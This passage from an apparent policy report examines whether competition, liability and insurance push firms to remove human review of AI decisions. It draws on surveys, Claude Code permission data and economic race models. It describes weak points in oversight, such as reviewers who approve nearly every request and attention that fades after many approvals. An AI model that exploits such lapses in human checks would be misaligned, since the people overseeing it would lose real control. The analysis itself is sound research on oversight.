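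These checks were automatic, and no person could have approved 1,000 orders a second. The case therefore shows how competition can remove a prior check but gives little evidence about the value of having a person do it. Speed also benefits an insurer's customers more than it benefits traders as a group. Someone whose claim is paid in seconds is better off even if every other insurer pays just as fast, so slowing all insurers down equally would hurt customers.

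### Who wants the check gone

In most of these industries, the customers who chose the firm wanted a weaker check, and other people bore much of the harm.

| Check | What the customer wants | Who else can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage application | Approval | Investors who buy the loan, and neighbors if house prices fall |
| Emissions test | A pass | People who breathe the exhaust |
| Credit rating | A high rating | Investors who trust it |
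| Pre-trade check | No delay | The broker, and firms that trade with it |

The customer can be harmed too. A borrower may be glad to get a mortgage and then lose the house three years later, but when choosing a lender, the borrower still prefers one that will approve the loan.

When software approves an insurance claim, the customer would rather not wait for a human handler, and if the payment is too high, other policyholders eventually cover it through their premiums. But customers need the handler if the software refuses a valid claim. Competition should therefore push insurers to drop human review of approvals quickly and openly, because they can advertise payment in seconds. Insurers don't advertise automatic refusals, but one that adopts them can lower its premiums, and customers will probably notice the price long before they learn how it handles refusals.

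Complaints are a poor guide to errors in both vehicle inspections and insurance claims. Drivers don't report a garage for passing their cars, so New York has to look for cheating itself. It carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some undercover, and suspended or revoked the licenses of 175 stations. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, but may not know that the refusal was wrong or that no person reviewed the claim.

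### When a rival offers a stricter check

Competition made ratings stricter when Standard & Poor's began to rate insurers in earnest, a business that the agency A.M. Best had long dominated. In a 2012 study, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that Standard & Poor's required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar rating, and that the insurers that sought a second rating were stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade.

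The insurers wanted a stricter check because it set them apart. If A.M. Best gave the same grade to insurers with a yearly chance of failure between 0.1% and 0.5%, the safest of them would look no better than the weakest. The safest would gain from a second rating only if the weakest couldn't get it, so a lenient new rating agency would have nothing to offer them.

The effect of competition can also depend on who pays for the check. A 2014 study by Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings responded more closely to companies' actual credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Egan-Jones's customers lost money if a rating was too generous, whereas Fitch's customers were the companies being rated. Egan-Jones's ratings also gave everyone else something to compare with those of Standard & Poor's.

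The same kind of competition could encourage human review if buyers had a reason to want it and a way to verify it. For example, a hospital choosing between two suppliers of diagnostic software might pay more for the one whose results a doctor checks, because the hospital would have to deal with the mistakes. It would need to see how many errors the doctor catches, since a supplier could otherwise charge for a doctor who signs off on results without checking them.

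## Surveys and usage records of AI at work

In the summer of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked in three surveys whether organizations would let an AI agent change live software without a person's approval. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a payment system. Some organizations have a person examine each change before it goes live. Others let a change through without human review if it passes automated tests.

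Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that enterprises became much more cautious. Among respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes on test results alone, or was preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

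### A fall of 19 points in a month

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that used agents. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence. If 90 of them were at organizations that used agents, and both groups were random samples, the true fall would probably be between 6 and 32 percentage points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

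But VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members, and the two groups may have come from different kinds of organizations. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Few organizations change their testing tools that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44%. In both months, these buyers were more willing than other respondents to drop approval, so their larger share of the group can't explain the fall. Among buyers at organizations with agents, the share willing to drop approval fell from 88% to 61%.

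VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the June survey of 157 organizations, all with at least 100 employees. Its percentages appear to include organizations without agents, so the table compares them with the August figures for all respondents.

| Would the organization let an agent change live software on automated tests alone? | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already does, for low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
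| Preparing to, within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Not in the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Other answers | About 11% | 18% |

Most of the change was in organizations' plans. The fall from 34% to 27% is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the other two changes would be too large for chance to explain if the samples were random. The surveys therefore give some evidence that organizations became warier of dropping review, but little evidence that they restored it where they had already dropped it.

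Roughly three in ten of these respondents worked at organizations that had already removed review for some low-risk changes. That conclusion is safer than any drawn from the change between July and August alone. Large companies did not lag behind smaller ones in June, when 70% of those with at least 2,500 employees allowed or were preparing for unreviewed changes, compared with 64% of smaller companies. VentureBeat warns, though, that only 57 respondents came from the larger companies.

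Organizations also planned to spend more on reviewers. 30% of the August respondents expected human review to be the investment in reliability that would grow the most over the next year, more than chose any other option. This is compatible with the plans to remove review, because an organization can stop reviewing low-risk changes and still hire people to check the others.

### Firms whose tests had already failed

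VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that 49% of respondents in July said an AI agent or feature had passed their tests and then caused a problem for customers. It also reports that these organizations trusted automated tests less than others did, yet were moving faster to let agents work without human approval. According to the title of Renascence's summary, 85% of them were doing so.

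Renascence's explanation, overconfidence in testing, fits poorly with the lower trust among organizations that had seen failures. Heavy use of agents could explain both findings. An organization that runs 50 agents will see more failures than one that runs two, and has more approvals to automate. Some failures may have happened because the organization had already removed review.

These answers are also relevant to the earlier idea that a firm will keep human review after seeing a rival's automation fail. The surveyed organizations kept going after their own failures, although the survey doesn't show how serious those failures were. If most were minor, continuing may have been sensible.

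Answers to a different question in an older survey suggest more caution. Fortune (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato. In July 2025, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. Firms in either group could still let an agent complete routine tasks unchecked.

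### How many firms use AI at all

VentureBeat's respondents are not typical of American business. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) puts the rate at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance.

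A firm that doesn't use AI has no AI outputs to review, so these figures limit how many firms can have removed review. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) finds that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function and that 66% of users relied on it only to help with tasks. If that 66% applies to the 18%, about 6% of all firms used AI in some other way. That 6% is a tighter limit but only a rough one, because a firm could describe AI as helping its staff and still send customers some AI-written emails without anyone checking them first.

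Most small firms don't use AI, but most people work at larger ones. Bonney and colleagues find that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share is between 50% and 60%. The few firms that use AI, and so could have removed human review of its work, therefore include many of those with the most customers.

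Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, report much wider use. They surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 69% of all the firms and 78% of the American ones used AI. Respondents chose from a list of technologies that included robots and autonomous vehicles, whereas the Census Bureau asks about AI in business functions. Yotzov and colleagues attribute the large differences between earlier estimates mainly to timing, question wording and who answers.

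According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. A rise in reported use across that date may not mean that more firms adopted AI.

Bonney and colleagues find that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, and in the four-country survey more than 90% reported no effect on employment over three years. Dismissals of many reviewers might have shown up in these figures, but firms can also end review by giving reviewers other work or not replacing those who quit. British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so review could disappear gradually without layoffs.

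Firms' predictions about their own AI use have become more accurate. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% ended up using it. Plans to remove human review may be less reliable. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share preparing to do so fell by more than a third in two months.

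### What programmers approve

Software companies can also record how people use AI. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action, such as running a command, unless the user changed the settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users turned off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code about 750 times did so in more than 40%.

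Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have replaced some human review with monitoring.

Growing trust is one explanation for the rise. Another, given in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that new users start with manual approval and take time to choose the settings they prefer. People who dislike the tool may also quit long before their 750th session, leaving users who were always more willing to let it work alone.

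Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, or that users had stopped reading them.

A test by Anthropic points to the second explanation. Hyrax, a software company, reports that people asked to approve 1,053 dangerous commands stopped 143, or 13.6%. Automated checking software stopped 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiments on hurried reviewers described earlier gave reason to expect this decline.

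Software seems to have done this type of review better than people. Even a firm with no competitors would have good reason to switch to it, since the firm would gain both speed and safety. However, Anthropic ran the test and sells the product, and the result depends on which dangerous commands it chose.

Users objected more often to plans, rejecting 39% of those in which Claude Code set out what it intended to do. A command to delete a temporary file takes a second to approve and seldom matters, but a programmer has a real decision to make about a plan to rewrite the billing system. A firm that stopped reviewing both commands and plans because of the 97% approval rate would lose the more useful check, which is the review of plans.

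### When the supplier changes the setting

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual subscribers and for firms on its Team plan. Auto mode is an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans. Firms on the Enterprise plan still had to turn it on themselves, though Anthropic planned to make it their default later.

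Many firms could therefore have stopped approving each action in the same month without reacting to any competitor. An economist who saw only the dates might mistake this for a race or for two firms waiting for each other. Records of AI use should show which settings a firm chose and which its supplier chose.

Competition may still matter among AI suppliers. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to let its agent work longer without interruption, and other makers of programming agents may feel they have to offer something similar. If they did, competition between a few AI companies could remove human checks in thousands of firms that were in no hurry to drop them.

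### Approving commands and reviewing code

Claude Code's approval requests cover the steps the agent takes while it works. A programmer can let the agent run commands without approval and still read every line of code before it goes into the product. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't show how much AI-written code reaches customers without anyone reading it.

Code-hosting services such as GitHub record who approved a change and when, so their records could show whether a company's practice matches its review policy. The company could count the AI-written changes that went live without anyone's approval. It could also look for approvals that came too quickly, such as a 500-line change accepted after five seconds.

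Reviewers may also have less time for each change. TinyFish's *Adoption rate is a dashboard metric* describes a study of tens of thousands of engineers in which those who adopted AI tools completed about 24% more code changes. If reviewers spent the same total time on these changes as before, they would have about 19% less time for each. The study counts completed changes but gives no measure of how carefully anyone read them.

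TinyFish also cites a survey of 306 practitioners, which found that 68% of agents in regular use ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Short runs limit how far an error can spread, but they don't guarantee human review, because an agent can pay a supplier in its third step and not wait for a person until its tenth.

Some managers want programmers to stop reading AI-written code. Majors (2026) describes overhearing two such managers in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, after a conference talk about large projects that AI had completed in weeks. One looked forward to showing the recording of the talk to engineers who resisted shipping code without reading it. Other people at the speaker's company told Majors that some teams were still cleaning up after the projects months later.

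This is only an anecdote, but it shows how one firm's apparent success could lead others to drop human review. The managers heard about the speed but not the cleanup. However, they were trying to copy a success, and there is no evidence in the account that the speaker's company competed with theirs.

### Customer service, banks and insurers

Customer service offers clearer examples of AI working without prior checks. The Information's *Recap* reports that AI agents handle 84% of visits to the software company Salesforce's support website, and that only 2% of requests go to a person. According to Illingworth, an AI agent answers 94% of staff questions to IBM's human resources department. A reply takes effect when someone reads and acts on it, so unless an employee approves each reply before it is sent, these companies have removed review for most requests.

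Both figures come from companies that sell such systems, and neither shows how many answers were wrong. A customer who gets bad advice and gives up looks the same in these figures as one whose problem the agent solved.

Official figures on AI use by banks and insurers give little information about who makes the decision. Two insurers could both report using AI for claims, even if one has a handler approve every payment and the other pays automatically. Lemonade's and Allianz's counts of automated claims are more informative, but each company chooses what to count and publish.

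The quarterly reports to regulators suggested earlier could supply more useful numbers. For each type of decision, a bank or insurer would report how many AI outputs took effect without being checked first, how many a person examined, and how many that person changed, with approvals and refusals listed separately. Suppose two insurers each decide 90,000 claims without review and 10,000 with it. Both would report that they had automated 90% of claims. But if the first pays all 90,000 unreviewed claims and the second refuses 9,000 of them, the first insurer's customers have much less to fear.

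### Whether rivals are the reason

None of these surveys or usage records relates the removal of review to how many rivals a firm has or what those rivals do. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger, more productive and better-paying British firms are more likely to use AI, as are firms with younger directors. VentureBeat compares large and small organizations. A large firm may have many competitors or none, so its size doesn't show how much competitive pressure it faces.

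The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) calls the effects of AI on competition in the industries that use it "under-researched". It is mainly about how AI changes competition, for example by making it cheaper for new firms to enter a market. That is a separate question from whether competition changes how firms check their AI.

Insurance would be a good industry for studying how competition affects human review, because American insurers sell different products in different states. Researchers would need to know when each insurer and its competitors stopped checking each class of claims in each state. They could then compare the same insurer in two states. If a competitor that pays claims without review entered Ohio but not Iowa, and the insurer dropped its own checks only in Ohio, the insurer's software and wages would not explain the difference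 well, because they are much the same in both states.

The order of events would help identify the kind of pressure. If the insurer dropped review after losing customers in Ohio, it was probably catching up. If it dropped review after the competitor announced its entry but before the competitor sold any policies, it was more likely acting preemptively. The comparison would fail if the insurer used the same claims rules nationwide, and researchers would also need to account for differences in law and fraud between states.

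VentureBeat could run a quicker test in its own survey by telling a random half of respondents, before asking about their plans, how many similar organizations had dropped human approval. Cullen and colleagues did much the same when they told Italian firms about robots. To reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, VentureBeat would need about 800 respondents, several times as many as it had in August. The result would show whether news about other firms changes plans, but not whether respondents feared those firms or were learning from them.

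### Why Ford brought engineers back

Ford returned 350 experienced engineers to quality work and, unusually, explained its mistake. Illingworth quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, as saying the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it Ford's design requirements would "produce a high-quality product". The requirements apparently left out some of what the engineers knew.

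In the same week, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. If the engineers returned only that month, they can't have caused the result, because the cars in the study were already on the road. The ranking suggests that Ford was competing on quality, which would give it a reason to restore human checks even if its rivals automated theirs.

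Ford also had a financial reason, because it often pays for the repair when a bad part gets past its checks. An insurer, by contrast, can save money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has pointed to falling warranty and recall costs.

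## Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a firm compensate the people harmed by its unreviewed errors, such as customers whose valid claims an insurer refuses. This raises the cost of removing review. When two firms are racing to be first, the higher cost can make the first removal happen sooner, although one would expect it to cause a delay. Insurance also affects the decision, because an insured firm may pay the same premium whether or not anyone checks its AI.

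### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula to decide what is reasonable. A firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden (B) was smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L). Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to people who oversee AI.

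For the insurer with $250 claims, a review costs $3.00 and an unreviewed claim causes $2.40 of expected harm, of which $1.40 falls on customers whose valid claims the AI refuses. If errors don't spread, review costs more than the harm it prevents, so the insurer can drop it without being negligent, and customers bear the $1.40. Under strict liability, the insurer pays the $1.40 but still drops review, because the $2.40 of harm is less than the $3.00 cost of review.

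Courts can easily miscalculate expected harm when judging negligence. If errors spread at the rate assumed earlier and two-thirds of claims already go unreviewed, one more unreviewed claim adds $7.20 of expected harm. A court that looked at that claim alone would count $2.40 and find no negligence. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm that happened.

Htin describes a harder case, in which a hospital's AI finds tumors from patterns that doctors can't see. Doctors couldn't verify the result however hard they tried, so the burden of checking is practically infinite and skipping the check isn't negligent. Htin still prefers a reformed negligence rule, arguing that strict liability would make developers pay for harms they couldn't foresee.

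Negligence law can also give rivals the same earliest date for removing review. Suppose courts treat removing review as negligent until year 5, with damages high enough to deter it, and as reasonable from then on. In the base example of two racing insurers, if one removes review alone in year 5, it is worth $100.6 million and its rival $91.5 million. If both remove it on the same day, each is worth $83.8 million. Each insurer has a reason to remove review as soon as the courts allow it, so both may well do so at once.

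### A yearly charge in the race

Strict liability works more like a running cost. In the base example, the first insurer to remove review raises its yearly profit from $10 million to $18 million and cuts its rival's to $7 million. Once both have removed it, each earns $11 million. Suppose an insurer without review also pays a yearly charge of *c* million dollars for the harm it causes.

The charge cuts the leader's yearly gain from removing review to 8 − c and the follower's to 4 − c. The follower therefore waits until

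4 − c = 30e^(−0.2t)

As before, *x* and *z* are the present values of a dollar received at the first and second removals. Leading and following are worth the same when

(110 − 10c)(x − z) = 100(x³ − z³)

For charges up to 4, this gives

x = [√(4 − 0.3c) − √((4 − c)/30)] / 2

Above 4, the follower never removes review, so z is zero and x = √(1.1 − 0.1c).

| Yearly charge | First removal in a race | Second removal | First removal if the rival must keep review |
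|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 2.0 | Year 10.1 | Year 6.6 |
| 1 | Year 2.2 | Year 11.5 | Year 7.3 |
| 2 | Year 2.3, or never | Year 13.5, or never | Year 8.0 |
| 3 | Year 2.4 | Year 17.0 | Year 9.0 |
| 4 | Year 1.8 | Never | Year 10.1 |
| 6 | Year 3.5 | Never | Year 13.5 |
| 8 | No reason to start | Never | Never |

If an insurer's rival must keep human review, each increase in the charge makes the insurer wait longer to remove its own. When the two race to remove review, a charge of 3 delays the first removal by only about four months, and a charge of 4 makes it happen earlier than it would with no charge.

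The charge has two opposite effects on the race. It makes each year of leading less valuable, since the leader earns only 11 − c more than the follower. But it also discourages the follower, so the lead lasts longer. The lead lasts eight years without a charge, almost fifteen with a charge of 3, and forever with a charge of 4. A permanent advantage of 7 a year is worth enough that each insurer would pay 58.6 to remove review in year 1.8. Above 4, the lead can't get any longer, so a higher charge only makes it less valuable and delays the first removal.

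At a charge of 2, both insurers may also keep review forever. An insurer that removed it first, at the best time (year 8.0), would be worth 99.8, slightly less than the 100 it is worth if neither ever removes it. Neither therefore has a reason to go first if it trusts the other to wait, but without that trust they race to remove review and each ends up worth 79.7. Among charges below 8, both insurers may keep review forever only if the charge is between about 1.45 and 2.45. Above that range, the rival would take so long to follow that an insurer would again gain by going first.

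At 8, the leader earns 18 − 8 = 10, the same as with review, so it gains nothing by dropping review first. An insurer might still do so if it were sure its rival was about to, because being left behind would cut its profit to 7.

A charge of 4 still helps, because the second insurer keeps its reviewers permanently and fewer customers face unreviewed decisions in the long run. But the charge doesn't stop the race, even if it exactly equals the harm to customers. Liability makes the leader account for its customers' losses, but the leader can still take profit from its rival by hurrying.

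These results depend on a charge that stays the same every year, like a fixed fine. Damages for errors should fall as AI improves. In the earlier version of the example, where an insurer bears falling error losses instead of a one-off cost, suppose the insurer must also compensate customers for losses half as large as its own. Every date then comes two years later, with the first removal moving from year 2.0 to 4.0 and the second from 10.1 to 12.1. Liability that follows the error rate has a steadier effect than a flat charge because it never permanently deters the follower from removing review. The race still brings the first removal forward by 4.6 years.

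### Whether the developer or the user should pay

An insurer's AI may make a mistake because the insurer didn't check it or because the developer built it badly. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models which of the two should pay for harm to others.

In the model, the user of an AI system chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns money but may cause harm. A reliable AI gives the right recommendation, while an unreliable one is right only half the time. The user can pay to check a recommendation, which sometimes reveals that the AI was unreliable. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but the user can't see how much it spends.

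A liable user checks the AI's recommendations whenever the benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. In the paper's numerical example, the risky action earns 4 and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20, along with a reputational loss of 4 for the user. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable recommendations. These numbers imply that a liable user won't follow a recommendation to take the risky action if it is less than 14% likely to be reliable. Between 14% and 89% the user checks each such recommendation, and above 89% it stops checking, which is the right point to remove review given how reliable its AI is.

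In that case, however, the developer invests nothing in improvements, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for improvements that users can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but users with little reputation at stake follow every such recommendation without checking it.

User liability is therefore better only if it makes users check, because it gives up the developer's investment in reliability. Even if users do make useful checks, developer liability may still be better. In the numerical example, it becomes better once the AI is about 65% likely to be reliable, although a liable user would keep checking until that likelihood reached 89%. At 65%, a liable developer would raise reliability to 76%, which is worth as much as the user's checks.

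De Chiara and colleagues also find that better checking can lead a liable developer to invest too little in preventing mistakes, because the developer may rely on skilled reviewers to catch them.

The model has one developer and no competition between users, so it can't show how either rule affects a race. In the insurers' race, if only the developer had to pay, firms would no longer be charged for removing review. The developer could raise its price to cover its costs, but this would encourage review only if firms that checked its output paid less.

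### A race in which everyone shares the harm

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much liability would end premature deployment in a very different race, between two developers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). The first to deploy it wins everything, but if the system is unsafe, the catastrophe hurts both equally.

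Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the cost of a catastrophe to each developer. The two positions are worth

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A developer faces the same expected cost from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect its choice. Leading is better whenever the prize, V, exceeds I/π, where I is the deployment cost and π is the probability of safety. If deployment costs 20, the chance of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100, they race once the prize exceeds 25. When both developers' losses are counted, it would be best to wait until the prize reaches 75.

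Liability that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan shows that it closes the gap if the leader owes at least twice the cost of the catastrophe (2D, or 200 in this example). Tan acknowledges that no developer could pay that much after global ruin, but smaller amounts would still delay deployment somewhat.

Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. But the formula assumes that they lose it only after a catastrophe. If they were certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example.

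If a scandal over unreviewed claims for spoiled food hurt all insurers equally, the harm would cancel out between them, as it does in a global catastrophe. Fear of a scandal therefore wouldn't stop an insurer from being the first to drop human review. In Tan's model, more liability always slows the race because the follower never deploys, so the leader's lead can't get any longer. The same is true of the insurers' race once the charge exceeds 4.

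### Firms that can't pay and victims who don't sue

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, credits Shavell and Summers with showing in the 1980s that such a firm's liability is effectively limited to what victims can collect, however much a court awards.

If removing review gives an insurer a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, the expected harm is $5 million a year. A new insurer with $10 million in assets would pay at most $1 million a year on average, while a large rival would pay the full $5 million.

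In the base example, the large insurer then never removes review. It would lose more than it gained by following the new insurer, and going first wouldn't stop the new insurer from removing review in year 11.5. The new insurer has no rival to preempt, so it waits until year 7.3, the best date for a firm with a charge of 1. The firms don't race, but the only one that removes review is the one that can't pay for its mistakes. If the new insurer had to pay in full and the large insurer had to keep review, the new insurer would wait until year 11.5.

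One remedy is to make the software's developer pay any damages the user can't. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that it may be desirable to apply this rule to manufacturers when their customers harm other people.

Even a firm with plenty of assets pays little if few victims seek compensation. If only one in a hundred wrongly refused customers recovered the loss, the insurer's cost would fall from $1.40 to 1.4 cents per claim. On 100,000 claims a year, it would pay $1,400 for $140,000 of harm. Class actions can help by combining many small losses, but customers first have to find out that they were wrongly refused.

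A court could also award more in the few claims that succeed. To give the insurer the full incentive in this example, it would have to award each successful customer a hundred times the loss. Firms can't easily set penalties this high by contract, because courts limit the penalties they enforce. American courts generally enforce only a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts have allowed more since 2015 if the penalty protects a legitimate interest, but the highest penalty allowed in Bauer's model of English law is four times the loss.

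### Reviewers who take the blame

A firm may also keep a reviewer mainly so that somebody else is responsible when the AI fails. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people can't stay alert while passively watching a mostly reliable system, so the driver took the blame for a flaw in the system's design.

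Liability rules can encourage users to check an AI's output without acting on what they find. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which the developer pays for harm if the user checked the output, and the user pays otherwise. Users then check more than is efficient. If they can prove that they checked but nobody can prove what they found, users who don't fear for their reputations may use the output even after discovering that the AI was unreliable.

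A poor reviewer can be more useful than a good one for protecting a firm from liability. Suppose a check costs $3, an approved action has a 0.4% chance of causing harm, and the firm would go ahead whatever the reviewer found. If the firm escapes liability only when the reviewer finds no fault, then under the model a reviewer who catches 80% of faults is worth paying for this protection when the harm would exceed $3,750. For a reviewer who catches 20%, the threshold is about $940, because that reviewer more often finds no fault.

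A firm has in effect removed review if its reviewer lacks the time, training and information to catch errors. Htin would treat it as negligent to put a person in that position. The reviewer's signature alone would then not protect the firm, and a court could ask how long the reviewer spent on each case and how many planted errors the reviewer caught.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. According to the European Parliament, it covers software. It imposes strict liability, so victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Bauer notes that it also requires firms to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when the technology makes either too difficult to prove.

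The directive will probably do little to protect human review of insurance claims or loans. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses from its AI agent. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use the directive, but Laura couldn't use a law like it to recover the value of her spoiled food.

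A second proposal, the AI liability directive, was broader. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that an AI system caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree.

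Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. For now, a European customer who loses money because of an unreviewed AI decision mostly has to rely on national law.

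In the United States, people have sued firms over AI decisions under existing laws, as in the suit over Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of two patients allege that the insurer used an algorithm to cut off care that doctors had recommended. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue others based on their contracts, because UnitedHealth's policy documents described clinical staff and doctors making the decisions.

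That ruling gives insurers a reason to keep human review if they have promised it, but also to stop promising it. An insurer that wants to automate refusals can first remove that promise from its policy documents.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening tools supplied by Workday, a software company, discriminated against applicants at many companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. American courts may therefore hold a supplier responsible as well as the firm that uses its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had done anything wrong.

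### How insurance prices review

Firms can insure themselves against liability, and the insurer then decides how much more they pay without human review. Htin argues that premiums work like the Learned Hand formula, since a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than its premium. But the measure's cost should be compared with the reduction in the premium, not the whole premium. If cover costs $500,000 a year without human review and $350,000 with it, the $150,000 saving alone doesn't justify review that costs $200,000 a year.

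If a firm pays the same premium whether or not it keeps human review, insurance cancels the effect of liability. Two competing firms with full cover would again remove review in year 2.0, even if courts awarded large damages. If removing review raises the premium by 4 a year, the increase has the same effect as a charge of 4.

To set the right premium, an insurer has to know whether reviewers catch errors. Bauer's *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models a professional firm that promises to pay its clients if an AI error gets past its staff. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, treats the promise as a way to show clients that the staff are still competent.

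Suppose the AI makes a provable error in 1% of jobs. One firm's practiced reviewers catch 80% of these errors, and another firm's out-of-practice reviewers catch 20%. A promise to pay $100,000 for each job with a missed error costs the first firm an average of $200 a job and the second $800, so the second is less willing to make it. But if an insurer covers the whole promise and can't tell the firms apart, it might charge both $500 a job. The first firm then gets no discount for keeping its reviewers in practice. An insurer that examined training records and staffing could charge $200 and $800 instead.

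Bauer finds that more insurance money doesn't make such promises more informative unless the insurer also audits the firm. The range of job values over which a promise can distinguish good firms from bad ones is proportional to the firm's own money plus the audited share of the insurer's. If the firm has $1 million and the insurer adds $4 million at a fair price, that sum is $1 million without an audit, $3 million if the audit identifies the firm's quality half the time, and $5 million if it always does.

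### When insurers withdraw

According to Bauer, some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers had started selling dedicated AI cover, with limits in the tens of millions per organization.

An insurance exclusion can encourage human review, because a firm with enough assets then bears the full cost of its errors. But a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay damages, has less to lose, and its victims can no longer collect from an insurer.

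Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that insurers could do lasting damage to contracts that promise human oversight by temporarily withdrawing cover. If a client would lose $100,000 from an uncaught AI error and could prove the failure 85% of the time, it needs a promised payment of about $118,000 to be made whole on average, which is more than the actual loss. Bauer assumes that courts will enforce such a penalty only if they see that such penalties help clients identify firms with capable reviewers. Penalties can do that only if firms have enough money to pay them and clients expect courts to enforce them.

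If insurers withdraw, firms can no longer afford large penalties, the penalties no longer give clients any information, and courts see less reason to enforce them. In Bauer's model of the English market, these changes become permanent if the money available to pay penalties falls to 1.5 times the value of a job for three periods. If insurance cover returns after one period, the old practice recovers. Bauer chose these numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from court decisions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger penalty, so the argument remains hypothetical.

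Insurance may also affect human review by increasing the use of AI. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the decisions of 300 firms in a market. With insurance available, 84% of the firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it, and fewer went bankrupt. The simulation holds moral hazard constant, so insured firms can't become more careless. It therefore can't show whether being insured leads firms to drop review, only that insurance could give more firms AI output to check.

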